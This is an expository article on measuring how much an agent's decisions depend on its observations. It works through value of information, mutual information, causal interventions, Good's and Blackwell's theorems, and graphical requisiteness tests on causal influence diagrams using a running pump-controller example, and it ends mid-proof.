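# Measuring how much an agent's decisions depend on each observation

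## What it means for a decision to depend on an observation

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do, such as a person, a firm, a thermostat or a computer program. Most agents take in more information than they use. A driver at a junction can see the traffic light, the clouds and the colour of the car in front, but only the light has much effect on whether she brakes. Understanding an agent, or predicting what it will do when circumstances change, requires knowing which information its decisions depend on and how strongly.

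Economists, statisticians, information theorists and computer scientists have each developed ways to measure how much a decision depends on an observation. Their measures do not always agree, partly because "depend" is ambiguous. Saying that a prescription depends on a blood test might mean that a good doctor would want the result before writing the prescription, or that a particular doctor writes different prescriptions for different results. If a careless doctor never reads the result, the prescription depends on the test only in the first sense.

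### Agents, observations and policies

An *observation* is a variable whose value is available to the agent when it decides. A dial that the agent could read but never does still counts, because availability is the only requirement. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in the same way, and its models list the variables available to the agent when it decides, whether or not the agent uses them.

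Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines a *policy* as "a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action" from everything the agent has seen and done so far. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define the agent itself as such a rule, meaning any function that takes a history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each available action. By that definition, a box that always emits the same symbol is an agent, because a constant function is still a function. But Abel and colleagues doubt that such a box has any agency, because its inputs cannot affect its outputs. Some dependence on observations therefore seems close to a precondition for being an agent in the ordinary sense, though this does not settle how much dependence is needed, or on which observations.

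Ranking policies takes a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome under that policy:

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome) × (utility of outcome)

A bent coin lands heads three times in four, and a player scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The policy "always guess heads" has an expected utility of 0.75. A player who matches the coin by randomly guessing heads with probability 0.75 has an expected utility of only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on expected utility, and here it is "always guess heads".

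The usual defence of averaging, rather than looking at the worst case or the most likely one, is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine restates. The theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries over outcomes, has no cycles in its preferences, and does not reverse a preference abruptly when probabilities shift a little. It also assumes that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Under these assumptions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function's zero point and scale are arbitrary, so a gain of 0.4 is meaningful only relative to the other gains and losses in the same problem.

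None of this specifies what the agent wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a 2025 decision theory paper, treats expected utility maximisation as an assumption about how well an agent pursues its ends, compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. The assumption is also demanding. Levine considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture gives the agent unlimited computing power. Real agents fall short of this ideal, which is best treated as a standard to compare them with.

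### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable. If an outcome has probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p, in units called bits, and entropy is the average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Each side of a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. For the bent coin, heads has a surprise of 0.415 bits and tails 2 bits, and their weighted average gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. If we use natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

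*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains in Y once X is known. Suppose a friend in the next room tosses a fair coin and calls out the result. Her call removes the whole bit of uncertainty if she is always right, and none of it if she calls at random. If she is right three times in four, whichever side comes up, the listener still has 0.811 bits of uncertainty, the same as for a toss of the bent coin, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. A friend who is wrong three times in four gives the same 0.189 bits, because a listener can reverse her calls. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, regardless of accuracy.

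*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) applies the same formula to the state of the world and the agent's action, to measure how much the state reveals about which action the agent will select. If the policy is deterministic, all the inputs it responds to together determine the action, so their mutual information with the action equals the action's entropy. An agent that nearly always does the same thing has low action entropy, so its actions can share very little information with anything it observes.

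### Causal graphs, and setting a value instead of seeing it

Mutual information is symmetric. The friend's call carries as much information about the coin as the coin does about the call, even though the coin causes the call. Showing the direction of influence requires a *causal graph*, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. Following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

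The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an arrow from X to Y means changing X still changes Y when all the other variables are held at some suitable values. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. For example, if we leave out the coin's flight, the flick of the thumb becomes a direct cause of heads. A graph contains less information than a full model because it shows which variables influence which, but not how.

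The rest of the model is a *mechanism* for each variable, a rule that gives the variable's probabilities given the values of its direct causes. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use the example of a garden sprinkler in *Causality*. The graph has one arrow, from sprinkler to grass. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on, and turns green with probability 0.3 if the sprinkler is off.

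Suppose a passer-by sees green grass. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that the sprinkler is on rises from 0.3 to

P(on | green) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.59

Suppose instead that the passer-by paints the grass green. This is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Judea Pearl writes it as do(X=x). In the model, a new mechanism that always yields green replaces the one for the grass, the arrow into the grass disappears, and every other mechanism stays the same. Painting the grass does not affect the sprinkler, so P(on | do(green)) = 0.3. Making the grass green therefore gives no evidence about the sprinkler, unlike seeing that it is green. Seeing the sprinkler on and turning it on do give the same probability of green grass, because nothing in this graph influences the sprinkler. P(green | on) and P(green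 | do(on)) are both 1.

A table of how often each combination of sprinkler and grass occurs does not show which one affects the other. A world in which green grass switches sprinklers on could produce the same frequencies, and in that world painting the grass *would* raise the chance of a running sprinkler to 0.59. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls a concept associational if the joint distribution of the observed variables is enough to define it, and causal if it is not. Correlation and conditional probability are associational, while influence and intervention are causal. He argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test.

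Two variables can also be correlated when neither influences the other. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) repeats the standard example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather increases both. Closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate. *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, an introduction to causal inference for machine learning researchers, gives a similar example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The needle is a good indicator of the pressure in the boiler, but moving the needle by hand does not change the pressure.

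Moving an instrument's needle may, however, affect whoever reads it, which makes interventions useful for studying agents. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways for an agent to interact with a system, "seeing" through its sensors and "doing" through its actuators. A researcher can interact with the agent in the same two ways, by logging what it observes and does or by changing what it observes.

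An analyst who intervenes must specify exactly which variable she is setting. If the wire between a gauge and a controller has snapped, moving the gauge's needle won't affect the controller, but feeding a false signal directly into the controller may change a great deal. A contributor to the discussion under *Causality* similarly requires each variable to have a well-defined operation for setting it and another for reading it. The intervention must also have no side effects. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a patient forced to take a drug against her religious convictions, who may fare differently from one who takes it willingly.

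MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish interventions that an agent can adapt its policy to from interventions that come too late for that. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn. If he learns that the lawn now has a type of grass that needs less water, he may change his watering habits. If the grass changes after he has settled on those habits and can't revise them, he carries on as before. Similarly, an agent that learned someone had jammed its gauge would do well to stop relying on it, so a researcher who wants to find out how its present policy uses the gauge has to keep the policy fixed and change only the reading.

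### Four questions about one observation

With these tools the ambiguity in "depends on" turns into four separate questions. Each has its own formal treatment.

| Question | Which policy it concerns | What an answer requires | Formal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the observation help an ideal agent? | Optimal policies | Probabilities and utilities | Value of information |
| Could it help, given only the causal structure? | Optimal policies | A causal graph that marks the decision and the utility | Criteria on causal influence diagrams |
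| Does the action carry information about it? | The agent's own policy | The joint distribution of observation and action | Mutual and directed information |
| Would the action change if someone changed it? | The agent's own policy | An experiment, or a causal model of the agent | Interventional dependence |

The second column matters most. To decide whether an observation would help an ideal agent, Everitt and colleagues compare the best expected utility that any policy can reach with the observation to the best that any policy can reach without it. Both figures are maxima over all policies, so they don't depend on how a particular agent behaves. Whether an observation could help given only the causal structure doesn't depend on a particular agent either, or on particular probabilities and utilities, because the analyst asks only whether *some* choice of probabilities and utilities that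 fits the graph would make the observation useful. By contrast, Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable would, in some circumstances, change the decision. This definition applies to any policy, including a bad one.

So the answers can differ in either direction. A gambler who picks lottery numbers from a horoscope has a policy that responds to the horoscope, and the numbers carry information about it, but an ideal agent would gain nothing by reading it. The doctor with the sealed envelope is the opposite case, because an ideal agent would gain by reading the contents but the doctor's decision doesn't respond to them.

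The assumption that the agent is optimal links the two halves of the table. If removing an observation would lower the best attainable expected utility, then every optimal policy must make some use of it. Otherwise, some optimal policy would ignore the observation, and the agent could follow that policy without it and score just as well. The converse does not hold, because an optimal policy can still respond to a useless observation, for instance by using it to break a tie between two equally good actions. The inference also does not apply to an agent that is merely good at its task.

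The two questions about an agent's own policy differ in the way Pearl distinguishes association from causation. Whether an action carries information about an observation is a question of association, which can be answered from a long enough log of observations and actions. *Memory Lens* (2016), for instance, uses measures of association to estimate how much of an agent's past its actions reflect beyond what it currently observes. Whether the action would change if someone changed the observation is a causal question, which can't be answered from the log without an experiment or further assumptions.

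### The pump controller

A small example illustrates all four questions. A tank supplies a building with water, and each morning its level is low or high with equal probability. A controller chooses between two pump settings, one meant for a low level and one for a high level. It scores 1 if the setting matches the level and 0 otherwise.

The controller cannot observe the water level directly. It observes a gauge, which shows the true level with probability 0.9 whether the level is low or high, and a wall display, which copies the gauge exactly, including its errors. The controller chooses the low setting when the gauge reads low and the high setting when the gauge reads high. There are four possible kinds of day, because the water level is either low or high and the gauge is either right or wrong.

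| Tank | Gauge | Display | Setting | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low | 1 | 0.45 |
| Low | High | High | High | 0 | 0.05 |
| High | Low | Low | Low | 0 | 0.05 |
| High | High | High | High | 1 | 0.45 |

The causal graph of the current controller has arrows from tank to gauge, from gauge to display and from gauge to setting, but none from display to setting. The display still counts as an observation because its value is available to the controller, but this policy does not use it. The gauge and display match in every row of the table, and they would match on every day of a maintenance log, however long the engineers kept it.

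Each day the controller also decides whether to run the pump at all, separately from choosing the setting. A pipe has burst on 1% of days, regardless of the water level, and an alarm lights on exactly those days. Running the pump with a burst pipe incurs a loss of L, stopping it when the pipes are sound incurs a loss of 1, and the other two combinations incur no loss. The controller's policy is to stop the pump exactly when the alarm is lit.

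The alarm is in the example because it is rare. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), a study of artificial agents that learn to send each other messages, warns that mutual information can be small when one message is far more common than another, even if the receiver's reply depends on which message arrives. The cost L is left as a variable because bursts differ in how much damage they do. A leak into a floor drain might cost little more than a needless stop, while a flood in a basement full of electrical equipment might cost many thousands of times as much. The alarm lights equally often in both buildings, and the controller responds to it in the same way.

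## Value of information: what an observation is worth to an ideal decision-maker

The worth of the pump controller's alarm depends on how much damage a burst pipe would do. Decision theorists measure an observation's worth by its *value of information*, which is how much the maximum expected utility rises when an agent can observe the variable before deciding.

Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint the 1966 paper in which Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, worked out the idea. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to tell a company some fact it is unsure of. The offer is worth the expected profit the company can make if it will learn the fact before deciding, minus the expected profit it can make without it, assuming the best available decision in both cases. In symbols, for an observation O with possible values o:

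value of O = Σ P(o) × maxₐ E[U(a) | o] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here E[U(a) | o] is the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen o. The maximum is inside the sum because an agent that can see O may choose a different action for each value, while one that can't has to choose a single action for all of them. Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, describes the calculation as solving the same decision problem twice, with the same probabilities and utilities, changing only what the agent can see when it decides.

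### The gauge and the alarm

The pump controller scores 1 when its setting matches the water level. Without the gauge, either setting matches half the time, so the best attainable score is 0.5 on average. With the gauge, the best policy is to follow it, which scores 0.9 on average. The gauge is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A clairvoyant who revealed the true level would be worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the most any gauge could be worth. Howard recommended using the value of clairvoyance as an upper bound on the value of any research into an unknown quantity.

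With the alarm, a controller deciding whether to run the pump never incurs a loss. Without the alarm, it has two sensible options: run the pump every day and lose L on the 1% of days with a burst pipe, or leave the pump off every day and lose 1 on the other 99%. The alarm is therefore worth the smaller of 0.01L and 0.99.

| Loss from running with a burst pipe (L) | Best policy without the alarm | Value of the alarm |
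|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always run | 0.02 |
| 40 | Always run | 0.40 |
| 99 | Either | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | Never run | 0.99 |

The alarm's value stops rising at 0.99, however bad the flood, because the ideal controller makes a new plan when it loses the alarm, and when floods are ruinous that plan is to leave the pump off. If someone secretly cut the alarm's wire and the controller kept its old policy, it would run the pump even on days when a pipe had burst. With L = 50,000, it would lose an average of 500 a day, about five hundred times the value of the alarm.

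### What the value depends on

The figure of 0.4 belongs to the whole decision problem. The same gauge, with the same accuracy, can be worth less in another.

The gauge's value depends on the prior probabilities. Suppose the tank is high on a fraction q of mornings, where q is at least one half. A controller without a gauge should always choose the high setting, which scores q, while following the gauge still scores 0.9. The gauge is therefore worth 0.9 − q, which falls to zero at q = 0.9. At q = 0.95, the probability that the tank is low after a low reading is only about 0.32, so the ideal controller chooses the high setting whatever the gauge shows.

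The gauge's value also depends on the utilities. Suppose the odds are even again, but using the high setting when the tank is low runs the pump dry and scores −k instead of 0. A controller that follows the gauge makes this mistake on 5% of days, so the gauge's value falls to 0.4 − 0.05k. Once k reaches 8, the gauge is worth nothing, because the ideal controller always chooses the low setting.

The value of an observation also depends on the available actions. If someone adds a third setting that scores 0.85 at any water level, the controller can score 0.85 without the gauge, so the gauge is worth only 0.05.

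Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that such a change makes information more valuable exactly when it makes the agent's best expected payoff a more convex function of her belief. For the original pump, let p be the probability that the tank is high. The best setting scores p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, so the graph of the best score against p is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. Reading the gauge moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, and either way the expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The third setting raises the bottom of the V, so the controller's expected score is already 0.85 before it reads the gauge.

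Because the arms of the V are straight, the gains and losses average out to zero if the controller starts on one arm and the observation never moves its belief past the bottom. For example, when the tank is high on 70% of mornings, a gauge with an accuracy of 0.6 or even 0.69 is worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this point to Radner and Stiglitz, who noticed in 1984 that a first small amount of information may have no marginal value.

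The value of an observation also depends on what else the agent can see. The wall display is worth 0.4 to a controller without the gauge and nothing to one with it. Observations can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, as in the main example of Howard's paper. In that example, a company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. Without observing either, the company's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96.

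| What the company learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The rivals' lowest bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Measured by range, the rivals' bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explained that a company that knows the rivals' bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing the cost only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money. He concluded that no theory based on probabilities alone could describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, and he meant this as a criticism of applying Shannon's information theory outside communications. In Shannon's theory, losing all your assets in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally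 probable.

An available observation is *material* if removing it, while keeping everything else the agent can see, would lower the best attainable expected utility. The alarm is material to the decision to run the pump. Neither the gauge nor the display is material while the controller has both, since either can replace the other. Graphical tests like the one in van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt's *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* can show that some observations are not material without using any numbers.

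### Why free information never hurts

In all these examples the value is zero or more. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that this holds in general. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version in an unpublished note, which later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

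The proof is short. Let a* be the best action for an agent that doesn't look. Then

Σ P(o) × maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ≥ Σ P(o) × E[U(a*) | o] = E[U(a*)]

The inequality holds because the agent can still choose a* after seeing o, so the best action then is at least as good as a*. The equality holds because averaging the expected utility of a* over everything the agent might see gives its expected utility before looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government choosing between tax regimes. If the government picks the best regime for each state separately, total income can't be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country.

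Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states the condition for a strictly positive gain: the agent must give some probability to seeing something that would make a* no longer the best action. Suppose the controller gets a second gauge, as accurate as the first, with independent errors. If the gauges agree, the controller has no reason to change its setting, and if they disagree, the readings cancel out and both settings score 0.5. The second gauge therefore gives information about the tank but does not raise the best attainable score.

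The theorem is about expected utility, so a true observation can still lead to a worse result on a particular day. In Pettigrew's example, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so you would stay in. If you learn that it is not raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and you go. If it is windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have got by staying in. Finding out whether it is raining before you decide still raises your expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

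Ahmed and Salow treat an observation as "free" only if it has no cost in money, time or opportunity, and looking doesn't affect any event on which the success of an action depends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary of the novel may cost nothing, but it spoils the suspense, so she is better off choosing without it.

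### Ranking signals without knowing the decision

Someone who buys a gauge without knowing what it will be used for would like one that is at least as good as its competitors for every prior, utility function and set of actions. The statistician David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as another in this sense exactly when the other could be produced from it by adding randomness, which economists call *garbling*. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the result.

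One direction of the equivalence is easy to prove. If adding noise to your signal produces mine, you can add the noise yourself and follow whatever policy I would have used, so your signal is at least as good as mine for every decision problem. The converse, that a signal at least as good for every decision problem can always be garbled into the other, is harder to prove. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved it for two possible states and left the general question open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

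If the wall display sometimes miscopied the gauge's reading, it would be a garbling of the gauge, and nobody would ever have reason to prefer it. Most pairs of signals are not related this way, because they usually differ in which mistakes they make as well as in how many. For example, the controller's gauge differs in this way from a second gauge that always reads low when the tank is low, but also reads low on 30% of the mornings when the tank is high.

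| | Original gauge | Cautious gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the tank is low | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correct when the tank is high | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Best score if running dry scores 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Best score if running dry scores −4 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The original gauge is better when both mistakes are equally bad, and the cautious gauge is better when running dry is much worse than the other mistake, so neither can be a garbling of the other. The cautious gauge is worth more in the last row even though it has less mutual information with the water level, about 0.49 bits compared with about 0.53 for the original, so mutual information doesn't determine which gauge is worth more either.

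With two possible states, one signal outranks another only if it has an equal or lower rate of one kind of error at every tolerated rate of the other kind. This condition is strict, and more pairs of signals can be ranked if they are compared over a narrower range of uses. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two such rankings, which can be applied to decisions between two actions.

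### When looking makes things worse

Good's proof concerns a single agent whose observations don't depend on how it will respond to them. This assumption can fail when other people are involved. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses the standard example of two firms that each choose how much to produce. For illustration, suppose that production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

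Now suppose one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own. The leader knows this and produces 6. The follower's best reply is 3, so the price falls to 3 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than it earned without the extra information. The follower would like to threaten to produce 4 regardless, but once the leader has produced 6, producing 4 would earn the follower only 8 instead of 9. As Bertschinger and colleagues put it, the follower cannot credibly ignore what it has seen.

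The damage comes from the leader's reaction. If the follower could look in secret, the leader would still produce 4 and the follower would lose nothing. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues similarly that the usual examples compare the equilibria of two different games. He shows that when one larger game includes both situations, a player can't be worse off at equilibrium if only that player's information improves.

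Something similar can happen when an observation is correlated with the agent's own future action. In a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her and the fare is 100. Once she sees that she is safely in town, paying has no further benefit, so she would refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind, so she gets 0. If she had to authorise the payment before knowing whether he would take her, she would do so and get 900. Being able to see where she is before deciding therefore leaves her 900 worse off.

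The proof fails here because it uses the same probabilities P(o) on both sides, but the traveller's chance of seeing the town depends on what she would do if she saw it. Pettigrew notes that the theorem also fails for *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates an action by how likely each outcome is given that the agent performs it.

The traveller and the follower lose because they choose again after looking and others can predict that choice, not because they have more *policies* to choose from. If the traveller could commit to the policy "pay on arrival", she would get 900 even with the observation. If the follower could commit to producing 4 whatever it saw, the leader would go back to producing 4. Whether the value of information can be negative therefore depends on what "attainable" means. It can't be negative for an agent that can commit itself in advance, since that agent can adopt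 the policy of ignoring the observation.

Ahmed and Salow discuss a stranger exception, in which an agent can't tell from her evidence exactly what that evidence is. Pettigrew's simplified version has a dial with four positions in a circle. A glance rules out only the position opposite the true one, leaving the true position and its two neighbours. If the dial is at an odd position, two of the three remaining positions are even, so a bet on "even" looks attractive but always loses. If the agent knew exactly which three positions remained, she could work out that the dial was at the middle one. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. The problem doesn't arise for the pump controller, because its gauge shows exactly one of two readings and the controller can tell which.

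### Perception without prediction

An agent can also be harmed by an observation that it uses badly. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, separates two steps that the classical definition combines. There is a state X that the agent can observe and a state Y that it can't, and a loss that may depend on both. Xu compares three ways of deciding:

- choosing the best single action without using X,
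- using X, but treating Y as unrelated to it,
- using X, and also updating beliefs about Y in light of it.

The value of *perception* is how much expected loss falls from the first to the second, and the value of *prediction* is how much further it falls from the second to the third.

In Xu's example, a car decides whether to change lanes beside a truck. The truck brakes 10% of the time. It also hides another vehicle, which cuts across 60% of the time when the truck brakes and 10% of the time when it doesn't, or 15% overall. Staying in lane has a loss of 0. Changing lanes has a loss of −1 (a gain) if the truck brakes and the hidden vehicle doesn't cut across, and a loss of 1 otherwise.

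A car that can't see the truck should stay in its lane. Suppose the car sees the truck brake but still puts the chance of a hidden vehicle cutting across at 15%. It expects a loss of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 from changing lanes, so it changes lanes. The true chance is 60%, which makes the expected loss 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Since the truck brakes one time in ten, the average loss is 0.02, and perception alone is worth −0.02. A car that also infers the correct chance from the braking stays in its lane, so adding prediction is worth 0.02 and the two together are worth zero.

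This is consistent with Good's theorem because the theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly on what it sees, and the car that perceives without predicting doesn't. Xu proves that the combined value of perception and prediction is never negative, and that it equals the classical value of information when the loss depends only on the unobserved state and the action. The choice of pump setting meets this condition. A controller that could read the gauge but thought it was unrelated to the tank would have no reason to follow it, so the gauge's value of 0.4 comes entirely from prediction.

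Real agents can depart from the ideal in more ordinary ways. A controller that never reads its gauge scores 0.5, although the gauge is still worth 0.4. A controller might also make the opposite mistake and rely on a gauge that is worth nothing. If the tank is high on 95% of mornings, a controller that bases every decision on the gauge scores 0.9, but it would score 0.95 by ignoring the gauge and always choosing the high setting.

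## Reading possible dependence off a causal influence diagram

Calculating the gauge's value of 0.4 required the odds on the water level, the gauge's error rate and the score for every outcome. An engineer inspecting a new system often has none of these numbers, but she may know that the display gets its readings only from the gauge. She can then conclude that a controller with the gauge has no use for the display, whatever the numbers are. Decision analysts and computer scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into a test that needs only a graph.

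### Three kinds of node

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of node. *Chance nodes* are ordinary variables, such as the water level. *Decision nodes* are the variables that the agent sets, and *utility nodes* are the quantities whose expected total it tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node stands for causal influence, as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision node, or *information link*, shows that the agent can observe a variable when it decides. For the choice of pump setting, the arrows are:

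- tank → gauge → display
- gauge → setting and display → setting (information links)
- tank → score and setting → score

The display has an information link because it is available, even though the current controller ignores it. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, says that such a diagram specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information.

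Every node in the diagram except the decision node has a mechanism, at least in principle. The decision node has none until someone chooses a policy, which specifies how the agent decides. The model then gives a full joint distribution over all the variables, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets out formally. Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people choose better, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training succeeds in optimising its objective.

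### When one variable is informative about another

Whether one variable carries information about another depends on what the observer already knows. Three small graphs cover all the cases.

In a *chain*, such as tank → gauge → display, the outer variables are related. A high display reading raises the probability of a high tank from 0.5 to 0.9. But someone who has already read the gauge learns nothing more about the tank from the display, so knowing the middle variable closes the path.

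A *fork* has a common cause in the middle. If we add the second gauge from the previous section, which was as accurate as the first and had independent errors, the graph is gauge ← tank → second gauge. If the first gauge reads high, the second reads high with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Once you know that the tank is high, the second gauge reads high with probability 0.9 whatever the first shows. Here too, knowing the middle variable closes the path.

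The rule reverses in a *collider*, where two arrows point into the same variable. We can treat the gauge's errors as a separate variable, a fault that occurs on 10% of days regardless of the water level and flips the reading. The graph is tank → gauge ← fault. If you have not seen the gauge, learning of a fault gives you no information about the tank, but if you have seen the gauge read low, you then know that the tank is high. Knowing the middle variable therefore opens the path, and so does knowing anything downstream of it, such as the display.

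A longer path can run with or against the arrows, and is open only if every step along it is open. A set of known variables *blocks* a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. The set *d-separates* two variables if it blocks every path between them.

If a set of variables d-separates two others, those two are independent given the set for every choice of probabilities that fits the graph. Otherwise, they are dependent given the set for at least one such choice.

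### The test for a single decision

To find out whether an observation X could be useful for a decision, an analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Check that X is not downstream of the decision. An agent can't observe a consequence of its choice before choosing.
2. Add an arrow from X to the decision, unless there is one already.
3. Find the utility nodes that are downstream of the decision.
4. Ask whether the decision and the agent's other observations together d-separate X from those utility nodes.
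5. If they do, X is *nonrequisite*, and the analyst deletes the arrow. If they don't, X is *requisite*, and the arrow stays.

Step 3 leaves out utilities that the agent can't affect. For example, news that the building's insurance premium will rise may predict a loss, but it doesn't help the agent choose a pump setting. Step 4 includes the decision among the known variables because any observation can affect utility through the decision. The step tests whether X also helps predict how well each choice would turn out.

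The display is nonrequisite because the gauge or the setting blocks every path from the display to the score. The gauge blocks the path that runs back through the tank, and the setting blocks the path that runs forward from the display. The gauge is requisite because the path gauge ← tank → score is open as long as the controller doesn't know the water level.

The test also applies to variables that the agent can't currently observe. Suppose we add a fault light. The path fault → gauge ← tank → score has a collider at the gauge, and the controller sees the gauge, so the path is open and the light could be useful. In the running example, the gauge and the light together reveal the exact water level, so the score rises from 0.9 to 1 and the light is worth 0.1. For a controller with neither gauge nor display, the path is closed and the light is worth nothing.

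For larger graphs, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this with a pencil. You mark the decision and the other observations, then start at a utility node downstream of the decision. You move backwards along the arrows, never through a marked node, and can turn forwards at any point. When you reach a marked node while moving forwards, you move backwards again. If you can reach X this way, X is requisite. You reach the fault light by going back from the score to the tank, forward to the gauge, which is marked, and back from there to the fault.

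A requisite observation may not be material. The gauge is requisite, but it isn't material while the controller also has a display that copies it exactly. The diagram shows only that the display depends on the gauge. It would be the same if the display miscopied one reading in five, and the gauge would then be material.

### Soundness and completeness

The test is *sound*, meaning it never deletes an arrow that matters. If X is nonrequisite, learning X does not change the expected utility of any action once the agent knows its other observations. The best action is therefore the same for every value of X, and the agent can do equally well by acting as if X always had some fixed value.

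Everitt and colleagues prove that in a problem with one decision, an agent can ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once without loss. It can't always do the same with immaterial observations. For example, the gauge and an exact display are each immaterial, but a controller's score would fall to 0.5 if it ignored both.

The test is also *complete*, which means that for every arrow it keeps, some choice of probabilities and utilities fits the graph and makes the observation material. No other test could delete more arrows using only the graph without making mistakes.

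A proof of completeness has to construct a problem in which the observation makes a better choice possible. Showing that the utility depends on the observation is not enough. The second, equally accurate gauge in the previous section gave information about the tank, and therefore about the score, without improving the controller's best score. An earlier attempt at a proof, by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999, wrongly assumed that an observation must be valuable if the utility depends on it.

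*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) summarizes the construction. If X is requisite, the graph must contain a *control path*, which follows the arrows from the decision to a utility node, and an *info path*, which is an open path between X and that utility node. The proof sets every variable off these paths to a constant and then chooses mechanisms for the variables on them.

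Suppose first that the info path has no colliders. Then one variable on it is the source of all the others. In the proof, this variable is a fair coin. The other nodes on the info path copy its value to X and to the utility node, while the nodes along the control path copy the decision. The utility is 1 if the decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise, so an agent scores 1 if it sees X and 0.5 on average if it doesn't.

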